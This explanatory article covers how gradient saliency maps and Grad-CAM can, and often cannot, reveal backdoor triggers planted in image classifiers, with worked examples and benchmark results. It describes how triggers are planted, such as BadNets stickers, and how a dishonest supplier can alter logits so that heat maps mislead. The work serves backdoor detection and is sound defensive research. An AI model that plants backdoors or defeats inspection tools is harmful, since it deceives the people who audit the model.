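# Telling planted backdoor triggers from genuine features in gradient saliency maps

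## What does a gradient heat map show, and what is the inspector looking for?

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On every other input the model behaves as its owner expects, so it passes ordinary accuracy tests. Since the trigger must influence the output, one way to search for it is to compute how strongly the output depends on each part of an input, draw the result as a heat map (a saliency map), and look for a highlighted region that should not affect the output. However, a working classifier also depends on many regions for good reasons, and the map highlights those too.

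*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example of a planted trigger. It describes a network that finds road signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers pasted a picture the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) at the bottom of the stop sign in some training images, changed the label to "speed limit", and trained the network without altering its architecture. The three resulting models, one for each picture, classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean images. The bomb model's average obscures a larger drop on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 76.3%, but a buyer without a clean network for comparison would probably not notice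 it. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Here, "speed limit" is the target class, the output that the backdoored model gives when the trigger is present. The attack success rate is the share of inputs that switch to the target class when someone adds the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) measures it on images from every class except the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a probability over the whole test set. Under the second definition, an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes, because a tenth of the images already belong to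 the target class.

A sticker is an easy trigger to think about because it sits in one part of the image, but not all triggers do. In TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, the test teams also planted triggers that tint the whole picture, for instance with a sepia filter. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), notes that such triggers defeat methods that look for a compact patch.

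### The input gradient

Suppose first that a classifier computed its score for a class as a weighted sum of pixel values. The size of each weight would then say how much each pixel matters, and it would say the same for every image. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear approximation works. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built the simplest saliency map on this. Write $y_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $x$. Near a particular image $x_0$,

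$$y_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

The vector $w$ is the input gradient, which one backward pass through the network computes for all pixels. The saliency map is its absolute value, $M_{ij} = |w_{ij}|$. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value across the three channels at each pixel.

The number at a pixel is the rate at which the class score would change if that pixel changed very slightly and nothing else did. This is narrower than the pixel's overall importance. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. The derivative also approximates only the effect of small changes, so it may not predict the effect of a large one, such as peeling a sticker off a sign.

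There is also a choice of which score to differentiate. The last layer of a classifier produces one unbounded number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}.$$

Simonyan and colleagues used logits. Their stated reason came from a neighbouring experiment, in which they generated images to maximise a class score: the probability of a class can rise simply because the scores of its rivals fall. Differentiating the softmax shows what this does to a heat map. For any pixel value $x_{ij}$,

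$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_{ij}} = P_c(1-P_c)\left(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_{ij}} - \sum_{k\neq c}\frac{P_k}{1-P_c}\,\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_{ij}}\right).$$

The bracket mixes the chosen class with its competitors, so a pixel can light up on the map for "speed limit" only because changing it would lower the score for "stop". The factor in front shrinks as the model becomes more confident. It is 0.0475 at the backdoored model's 95% confidence on the Post-it sign, and about 0.001 at 99.9%. Rescaling a single image's map for display removes this factor. But when maps from several images are added together, the images with the most confident predictions contribute almost nothing.

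Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, also starts from the logit but stops the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, coarse grids that each record where some learned visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the $Z$ positions of each feature map to get one weight per map, adds the maps up with those weights, and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function):

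$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Because Grad-CAM's weights multiply activations, a region scores highly only if it contains a pattern that pushes the class score up, not merely because the score is sensitive to changes there. The maps are coarse: for VGG, a common classifier of the time, they have 14 × 14 cells, so on a 224-pixel image each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels and a small sticker may fill just one. But they depend much more on the class than input-gradient maps do. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, a pixel-level variant of the input gradient, gave nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog", whereas Grad-CAM separated the animals.

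Both groups judged their maps partly by how well they located the object. Simonyan and colleagues entered theirs in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a localisation error of 56.5% for Grad-CAM, compared with 61.1% for input gradients on the same network. This is the wrong measure for finding a backdoor, because a map that covers the stop sign but not the Post-it trigger would score well.

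### With the trigger in the image, or without it

Guo and colleagues separate defences that examine an input from defences that examine a model. What a heat map could reveal depends on which kind of defence it is used for.

In the first setting, the inspector has a suspicious input, such as the camera frame on which a car failed to stop. If a backdoor fired, the frame contains the trigger, and the class the model returned is the target class. The inspector can therefore differentiate that class's score and check whether the map highlights the sticker or the sign. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a detector for pretrained image encoders, works in this setting, but instead of using gradients it masks more and more patches of an image and tracks the encoder's output vector. If the image contains a trigger, the vector barely moves at first because the trigger dominates it, then shifts sharply once the masking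 has damaged almost half of the trigger.

In the second setting, the inspector has only the model and some clean inputs. TrojAI concentrated on this case because organisations often obtain models from outside suppliers and never see the training data. Its teams built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, to test detectors. None of the inspector's images contains the trigger, so a map cannot highlight it. At most, the map can mark places where a small change would raise some class score unusually fast, and the inspector has to hope that the trigger would go in one of them. The inspector also doesn't know the target class. On a clean stop sign, the map for the model's own answer is a map for "stop", which is of little use. Covering every class of a thousand-class model takes a thousand backward passes per image, and if pixel-level maps for different classes look as alike as Selvaraju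 and colleagues found, comparing them by eye will reveal little.

Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of one backdoored sign detector that were active if and only if the trigger was present. On a clean image these neurons output zero, so Grad-CAM multiplies their weights by zero. They also add nothing to the input gradient, because a ReLU unit that is off passes back a gradient of zero. To the extent that a backdoor runs through neurons like these, neither map of a clean image will show it, although computing gradients on many noisy copies of the image (noise augmentation) can change which units are on.

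### Genuine features, shortcuts and planted triggers

A region that lights up may be any of three things. It may be a genuine feature, a property that bears on the correct answer, such as the octagon and lettering of a stop sign. It may be an accidental shortcut, a pattern that happened to accompany a class in the training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of cows that always appear on grass. Or it may be a trigger that someone planted.

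The second and third can be the same object. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in the ImageNet training set and left the labels, which were still correct, unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a picture from another class made the model more likely to predict "cat". The model could have learned the same rule without an attacker if people had often photographed cats in hats. Khaddaj and colleagues also made an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to other pictures, without tampering with its training, and they cite earlier work in which deer antlers had the same effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The antlers are an awkward case because they are good evidence when they are on a deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022)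 argues that most known kinds of planted backdoor have counterparts in clean models, which it calls natural triggers.

A shortcut and a planted trigger differ in how the model came to rely on them, which the gradient cannot show. The gradient depends only on the model's current weights and the image, and it measures how sensitive the score is to changes in that image. If a poisoned training run and a clean one ended at the same weights, their heat maps would be identical for every image.

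Tracing a feature's history requires a different kind of measurement. Khaddaj and colleagues define the strength of a feature as the change in the expected model output, on examples that have the feature, when the training set contains $k+1$ such examples instead of $k$. They trained 100,000 models on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training data to estimate this for a red square planted on 1% of the images. An inspector who has only the finished model cannot do this. One who also has the data can find the strongest feature, but still has to assume that it is the attacker's work. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that triggers and natural features are indistinguishable without knowledge of how the data is distributed, and that every defence has to rely on some assumption.

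An inspector looking at a gradient heat map of a stop sign can usually rule out a yellow square as a genuine feature, because they know that yellow squares have no bearing on what a stop sign means. This does not show that anyone put the square there on purpose.

The main alternative to reading heat maps is trigger inversion, which searches by optimisation for a pattern that makes the model output a chosen class. The inspector stamps a trial pattern on a batch of clean images, computes the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to the pattern, adjusts the pattern, and repeats. This uses the same sort of derivative as a saliency map but follows it for many steps. Neural Cleanse, the best-known version, looks for the smallest working pattern for each class and flags a class whose pattern is abnormally small next to the others, as *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep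 Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI. In each of the four image-classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best inversion team scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Another team's inversion method scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of those rounds. Inversion takes a lot of computation and assumes a small, consistent trigger. It can also mistake genuine features for triggers. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows Neural Cleanse recovering a highly successful "trigger" that looked like an airplane for CIFAR-10's "airplane" class, which had no backdoor.

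## Why does the heat map often mark the real object instead of the trigger?

The input gradient covers only very small changes to an image, whereas adding a trigger is a large one. A model can respond strongly to the large change while barely responding to the small one. A made-up model with two inputs shows how wide the gap can be. Let $s$ be the strength of a genuine feature of some class, and let $t$ be the strength of a trigger for that class, where 0 means absent and 2 means fully present. The class score is

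$$y(s,t) = s + 10\,\sigma\big(20(t-1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ acts as a switch that turns on as $t$ passes 1. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s} = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial t} = 200\,\sigma(1-\sigma),$$

with $\sigma$ evaluated at $20(t-1)$.

| Trigger strength $t$ | What the trigger adds to the score | Gradient for $s$ | Gradient for $t$ |
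|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (absent) | about 0 | 1 | about 0.0000004 |
| 1 (halfway) | 5 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 (fully present) | about 10 | 1 | about 0.0000004 |

The full trigger raises the score as much as ten extra units of the genuine feature would, but the genuine feature is more than two million times brighter on the heat map, with or without the trigger in the image. A small change in $t$ doesn't flip the switch, which is off in a clean image and on in an image with the trigger. The inspector therefore sees the object both when examining a suspicious input and when testing a model on clean inputs. The trigger is brighter than the object only while $t$ is between about 0.74 and 1.26, so noise that pushes $t$ into that range can change the map.

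Image classifiers mostly use ReLU units rather than sigmoids, but two ReLUs can make the same switch. The function $50\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.9)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1.1)]$ also climbs from 0 to 10, and its gradient is zero except between $t=0.9$ and $t=1.1$. A single ReLU would not level off, so a backdoor that ran through one could show up brightly in the heat map once the trigger was in the image. Tests on models with known triggers are needed to find out how flat the response of real backdoors is.

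Integrated gradients is a common remedy for flat gradients. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, usually all black, to the actual image, then multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's change from the baseline. For an image with $s=1$ and $t=2$, and a baseline with both at zero, it correctly assigns 1 to $s$ and about 10 to $t$. For a clean image it assigns zero to the trigger, because $t$ stays at zero along the whole path. The method therefore helps only an inspector who already has an image containing the trigger, and even then it assigns zero to a black sticker if the baseline is black, because those pixels don't change.

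### Confident predictions

The switch flattens only the trigger's gradient, while the softmax function flattens both the trigger's and the object's. With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability $p$ is $p(1-p)(\nabla y_1-\nabla y_2)$. At $p=0.999$, the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks the gradient about a thousandfold at every pixel. Because this factor is the same for every pixel, it cannot by itself explain why the object appears brighter than the trigger.

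When an inspector adds up probability gradients from several images, an image that contains the trigger can count for almost nothing. A successful trigger tends to make the model very confident, and the gradient of a probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1. Suppose that the two-feature model has one rival class, whose logit is always 0, and that $s=1$. Without the trigger, the model gives the target class a probability of 0.73. With the trigger, the probability is 0.99998, and the map is about 12,000 times fainter.

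Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the gradient of the training loss is close to zero for confident examples, so random noise left over from training can dominate it. This is another reason to differentiate the logit instead. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient-based maps varied a good deal depending on whether they explained logits or probabilities, and logits gave better localisation.

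### The same predictions with a different map

Logits have a problem of their own, which is that a model's predictions don't determine their gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret show this in one step. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every logit. Then

$$\frac{e^{y_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{y_k+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{y_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{y_k}} = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}},$$

so every probability stays the same for every image. But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla y_c$ to $\nabla y_c+\nabla g$, and $g$ can be anything.

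In the two-feature model, suppose $u$ is the brightness of a corner pixel that neither class uses. If we add $g=-s+3u$ to both logits, the target class's logit becomes $10\,\sigma(20(t-1))+3u$ and the rival's becomes $-s+3u$. The model's predictions and confidence don't change. But its map for the target class now shows a bright spot in the corner and nothing at the genuine feature.

A dishonest supplier could deliberately alter a model so that its heat maps mislead. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes such an alteration to VGG19, a standard image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Heat maps computed from the altered model's logits highlighted the upper left corner, whatever class the model assigned to the image, while maps computed from its probabilities did not change.

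The argument proves that a logit map can be arbitrary, but not that the maps of ordinarily trained networks are, because it gives no reason to think training adds a misleading $g$. In fact, Srinivas and Fleuret treat the orderly look of ordinary networks' gradients as a puzzle. The argument also doesn't apply to differences between logits, since $g$ cancels in $y_c-y_k$. An inspector worried about a planted shift can therefore differentiate the target class's logit minus a rival's, which also avoids the softmax's shrinking factor. This would not help in the two-feature model, where the difference is also flat with respect to the trigger.

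Maps computed from probabilities can also be unreliable. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a tiny, rapid ripple $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=1000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 1. Two models that behave almost identically can therefore have very different maps, even after the softmax.

Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier contains an accidental model of what images look like. If all classes are equally common, the logits can be read as defining a density over images, $p(x\mid y=c)\propto e^{y_c(x)}$. The logit gradient then points towards images that are more typical of class $c$ under that density. They conjecture that maps look sensible when this density resembles the real distribution of images.

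To test this, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They trained one network with a penalty that pulled the implied density towards the data, a second with a penalty that pushed it away, and a third with a penalty on the size of the gradient. They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked as least relevant with the image's mean value and measured accuracy. Accuracy held up best with maps from the first and third networks and worst with maps from the second.

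Maps from the first and third networks also identified the unpenalised network's unimportant pixels better than that network's own maps did. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that it is best to avoid using logit gradients for interpretation. They cannot explain why ordinary training would align the implied density with the data, so the idea that it does remains a conjecture supported by experiments on small images. If it is right, a map for "stop" marks the stop sign partly because typical images of the class contain one, and it would do so whether or not the model also had a backdoor.

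### Feature leakage

Gradient maps can also mark parts of an image that contain nothing relevant. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built BlockMNIST, a data set in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image has two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other holds a square with lines through it, which is unrelated to the label. The order of the blocks is random.

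Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% test accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions. Even so, the gradient maps of an ordinary ResNet-18 and a plain fully connected network highlighted both blocks.

Shah and colleagues' explanation is feature leakage, in which the map for one image also highlights the places where evidence appears in other images from the data set. They checked this by putting the digit on top in every image. Maps from ordinary networks trained on that version highlighted the digit and suppressed the square.

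They also proved a result for simplified data in which each input consists of $d$ blocks. One block, chosen at random from the first $d/2$, contains a signal that reveals the label, and the rest contain weak noise. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a maximum-margin classifier (one that separates the classes by the widest possible gap) whose gradient has the same size on all of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero on the others. With ten blocks, the map marks five equally, although only one holds the signal. Ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way. The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, and it does not cover deep networks.

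Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study why networks are easy to fool in *Feature Averaging*, but their results also suggest a possible mechanism here. They prove that when a two-layer ReLU network is trained on data with several distinct clusters, gradient descent pushes its hidden neurons towards weights that average the clusters' features. Such a neuron would pass some gradient back to all of its features, including those missing from the current image.

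Nobody knows in advance which pixels matter in a natural photograph, so Shah and colleagues used an indirect test. They trained one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest, then compared their accuracy. For a fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, the large-gradient pixels gave higher accuracy. On small pictures of clothing, the gradient ranking was mostly no better than a random one. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the small-gradient pixels gave higher accuracy when less than 40% of the pixels remained. However, the test measures how much information the pixels hold for a new network, which may use them differently from the original.

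Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, largely removed the problem in both experiments. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, re-examined BlockMNIST with integrated gradients because they considered raw gradients unreliable when a model saturates. They measured leakage as the size of the attributions inside the irrelevant square, which should be zero. Leakage fell from 3.657 for an ordinary network to 3.324 with a weak form of adversarial training and 2.313 with a strong form, but it did not disappear. Since it persisted with integrated gradients, it is more than a side effect of flat gradients. Yang and colleagues' training penalty lowered leakage to 2.259, but accuracy fell from 99.12% to 93.05%.

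Yang and colleagues say the ordinary network gives real weight to the square, but the blanking test suggests that its predictions don't depend on it. Both can be true, because blanking out the square can change a score without changing which class scores highest.

Leakage is not universal either. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) paired small ImageNet pictures and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. As in BlockMNIST, the relevant picture could be in either position. Yet when an espresso was paired with a baboon, the gradient maps they show mark only the espresso, the relevant picture. The network was a pretrained ResNet-18 with about 77% accuracy, and the evidence is a set of example maps rather than a measurement, so it is hard to tell which difference from BlockMNIST matters.

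Leakage can waste an inspector's time, because a bright patch on an empty background may only mark a place where the object appears in other images. But leakage might also help. If an attacker always puts the sticker in the same corner, the model learns that evidence for the target class appears there, and the map of a clean image could highlight that corner. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) reports a result that fits this idea. It acknowledges that revealing a trigger with a heat map of a clean image is difficult, but it also finds that the target class's heat map stays much the same from one clean image to the next. The two-feature model could never leak in this way, because its gradient for an absent trigger is practically zero.

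### Does the map depend on the model at all?

Some maps show the object because the method mostly traces the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the others as trained. In the second test, they shuffled all the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. If a method explains what a model has learned, its maps should change greatly in both tests.

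The plain input gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps of a bird barely changed as the researchers destroyed an ImageNet classifier layer by layer. For a network trained on shuffled labels, it still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although those labels had nothing to do with the digits' shapes.

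With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the attributions lost all correlation with the original almost immediately. The outline remained partly because this method multiplies the gradient by the input, which leaves the image visible in the map.

Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in an image and involves no trained model. They explain the resemblance using a network with a single 3 × 3 convolutional filter followed by ReLUs and a sum. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring ReLUs are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there and changes at the edges. An untrained network of this kind will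 therefore outline any object in the image. Crisp maps from adversarially trained networks also call for some caution, because *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found that these networks' gradients generally concentrate on the edges of the input image.

Yona and Greenfeld later argued that the choice of task distorted the results of these tests. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so the maps for a random network and a trained one may both correctly highlight it. When they trained networks on tasks where the correct map would not simply highlight the digit, such as deciding whether its bottom half was missing, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for random and trained networks.

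*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues that the randomisation test gives noisy maps good scores. Two maps of independent random dots have nothing in common, so a method that produced only random dots would get an excellent score. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves backpropagation unmodified was sensitive to randomisation, and suggests that random weights may make gradients noisier. Some of the gradient's good score may therefore come from noise.

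Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the upper layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change to the upper layers can make the grass affect the output. Regions with large activations usually stay influential. If one group of activations is at least ten times larger than another group of equal size, their formula gives the group with smaller activations at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron with random weights. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomising that layer may hardly affect the output. A faithful map should then change little, so it would score poorly on the test.

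When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how much the prediction fell, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient. They recommend weight randomisation only as a yes-or-no check on whether a map depends on the weights.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the check to a new image classifier, and takes the low similarity as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. That inference is too strong. The two-feature model's gradient map passes the check because randomising the coefficient of $s$ changes the map, but the map misses the feature with the largest effect on the score.

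### What an object-shaped map is worth

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, argue that the usual way of judging maps makes matters worse. A method designed to outline the object of a given class as precisely as possible may produce a map close to that of a perfect classifier, even if the model being inspected does something else. Their argument rests on definitions and an example rather than a measurement, but it describes the inspector's difficulty well. A backdoored model is supposed to behave like a good classifier on clean images, so an inspector should expect an object-shaped map from it.

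In the two-feature model, the score without the backdoor is $s$, and its gradients are 1 and 0. With the backdoor, the gradients on a clean image are 1 and 0.0000004, which is too small a difference for anyone to tell the two maps apart.

A map that marks the real object is only weak evidence that a model is clean, unless clean models produce such maps much more often than backdoored ones. Suppose that half of the models under inspection have backdoors, roughly as in TrojAI, and that the map marks the object in a hypothetical 95% of clean models and 90% of backdoored ones. Seeing the object on the map then lowers the probability of a backdoor from 50% to about 49%. The real rates may differ by more than this. Checking a hundred more clean images may add very little, because none of them contains the trigger.

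## How often do heat maps find a trigger that is known to be there?

A heat map is easier to check on an image with a planted trigger than on an ordinary photograph. When an experimenter pastes the trigger onto an image that a backdoored model classifies correctly, the model's prediction switches to the target class. The two images differ only in the trigger's pixels, so those pixels caused the switch, and a heat map that explains the new prediction should highlight them.

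Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that using backdoored models also largely avoids a problem with tests that delete a map's highest-ranked pixels. Deletion produces images unlike any in the training data, so the model's score may fall for that reason alone, whereas a backdoored model is trained on both clean and triggered images.

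Even a known trigger is an inexact standard for judging a heat map, because the model may need only part of the trigger, and a faithful map would then mark only that part. Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, propose testing with backdoors that respond to a narrower range of patterns.

It also matters how much the inspector knows, and published tests often mix three different tasks:

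- **Confirmation:** the inspector suspects a particular pattern, has an image that contains it, and checks whether the map marks it.
- **Triggered-image search:** the inspector has an image that contains a trigger, but doesn't know what the trigger is or where it is.
- **Clean-image search:** the inspector has only the model and some clean images.

In most of the experiments below, the researchers knew the trigger and had images that contained it. The scores therefore mainly measure how well heat maps confirm a known trigger, and provide very little evidence about how well they reveal an unknown one when only clean images are available.

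### Scoring maps against a known patch

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers in 36 ImageNet classifiers that used the VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet architectures. Eighteen of the models had a single target class and a grey square as the trigger. The square was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide and was either fixed in the bottom right corner or placed at random. These backdoors worked on 82% to 100% of triggered images. The other 18 models had eight target classes each, with triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture.

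The study compared seven methods. Four of them use gradients: the plain input gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from the previous two. The other three change the image and measure how the output changes. Occlusion slides a window across the image, covering one part at a time. Feature ablation alters fixed groups of pixels, one group at a time. LIME hides different combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the results. These three are slower, and feature ablation took more than 75 seconds per map on VGG-16.

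To score a map, Lin and colleagues first ran the Canny edge detector, which smooths the map, finds sharp changes in brightness and links them into edges. They then drew the smallest rectangular box that contained every edge. Their first measure, intersection over union (IoU), is the area that the box and the trigger share divided by the total area they cover. A 60×60-pixel box centred on a 40×40-pixel trigger would score 0.44.

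Their other main measure, the recovering rate, is how often the model returned to the correct class after they copied the original image's pixels back into the box. They drew 100 test images from ImageNet's validation set for these measurements.

Averaging their single-target scores over the three networks and two kinds of placement gives the following results.

| Method | IoU, 20-pixel trigger | IoU, 40-pixel | IoU, 60-pixel | Recovering rate, 20-pixel | Recovering rate, 40-pixel | Recovering rate, 60-pixel |
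|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Occlusion | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Feature ablation | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

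The plain gradient does much better here than the two-feature model suggests. Restoring the contents of the boxes undid the misclassification about three-quarters of the time. If these backdoors had switched fully on and left no gradient, the boxes would have landed on the object, and restoring their contents would rarely have helped.

Results varied widely around this average. For 60-pixel triggers, the input gradient's recovering rate ranged from 0.24 on VGG-16 with the trigger in the corner to 0.98 on AlexNet with the trigger at random positions. Lin and colleagues found that on VGG-16 the map marked only the edges of large triggers, so enough of the trigger remained to keep fooling the model. In another example, an image of a harvester with a bright yellow square in the corner was classified as a "tench" (a kind of fish), and the map highlighted the hay.

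Recovering rate and IoU can disagree, because enlarging a box beyond the trigger restores more of the original image but lowers the IoU. On a 224-pixel image, a box around the whole picture would remove every trigger, but its IoU would be 0.01 to 0.07. For ResNet-50 with a 20-pixel trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had a perfect recovering rate and an IoU of 0.16, equivalent to a box of about 50 × 50 pixels around the trigger. An inspector could still use such a box, since it narrows the search to about 5% of the picture.

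LIME shows the same pattern. According to the paper's abstract, one method uncovered the entire trigger region. On the multi-target models, LIME's recovering rate was at least 0.96 in 16 of 18 cases, but its IoU averaged only 0.34, so its boxes usually covered much more than the trigger. This is partly due to the boxing rule, which draws one rectangle around both the trigger and a distant part of the object if a map marks both.

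The recovering rate supports only confirmation, because it requires the original image, which an investigator with a suspicious photograph doesn't have. The IoU scores are closer to triggered-image search, since the boxing rule doesn't use the trigger's location. But Lin and colleagues knew every image contained a trigger. An investigator would also have to decide whether each box held a trigger or a genuine feature, which these scores don't measure.

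### Comparison with an edge detector

A pasted square has sharp edges, so a method might mark it without using the model. To check for this, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) included an edge detector in their comparison in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. Four were triggered by a patch, such as a smiley emoji or a strawberry, four by a visual style applied to the whole image, and four by an everyday object already in the photograph, such as a fork.

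They tested heat maps only on the patches, which were 64 pixels wide. During training, they varied the patches' colours and positions and blurred their edges so that the network would not just learn to look for a sharp border. They ran 16 saliency methods on 100 images with patches, using the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same patch trojans. They scored each map by its correlation with a mask that had ones inside the patch and zeros elsewhere.

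Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including the plain input gradient and LIME, did modestly better than it on average. The other ten, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, did not.

Heat maps did poorly here, but the score may have underrated some of them. The maps could contain both positive and negative values. If a map has large values of both signs inside the patch, they partly cancel, so its correlation with a mask of ones is low even though the map highlights the right place. The plain input gradient may have done better than its more elaborate variants because people usually take its absolute value.

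Occlusion's success also conflicts with Lin and colleagues' results, in which it was among the weakest methods for 40-pixel and 60-pixel triggers. Occlusion's performance depends on the size of its window and how far the window moves at each step. Lin and colleagues used default settings and acknowledge that others could work better. The studies also used different triggers and scores, so neither ranking reliably predicts which method will work best on a new model.

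Casper and colleagues' correlations support using saliency maps to confirm a known trigger, because they measure how well a map fits a patch whose outline the researchers already had. The test includes no rule for picking out a suspicious region. Casper and colleagues also warn that planted trojans may be easier to find than ordinary faults, because models tend to learn a strong association between the trigger and the output.

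### Choosing the class, layer and training epoch

Studies that show a few Grad-CAM maps can look more encouraging, partly because the researchers know which map to show. In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an AlexNet to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign and planted a small square as the trigger. The attack succeeded on 81.6% of triggered images, and the model classified 96.9% of clean images correctly. They drew Grad-CAM maps from the final convolutional layer for both the true class and the target class.

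When the image contained the trigger, the backdoored model's map for the target class highlighted the trigger, while its map for the true class looked different. On the clean image, its maps showed little response for either class. In a normal model, adding the trigger hardly changed the maps.

An inspector who wants to know why the model didn't recognise the stop sign might draw the map for "stop" instead of for the model's answer, and may miss the trigger as a result. If the image were clean, even knowing the target class would not have helped in this example. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding that the trigger neurons are inactive on clean images.

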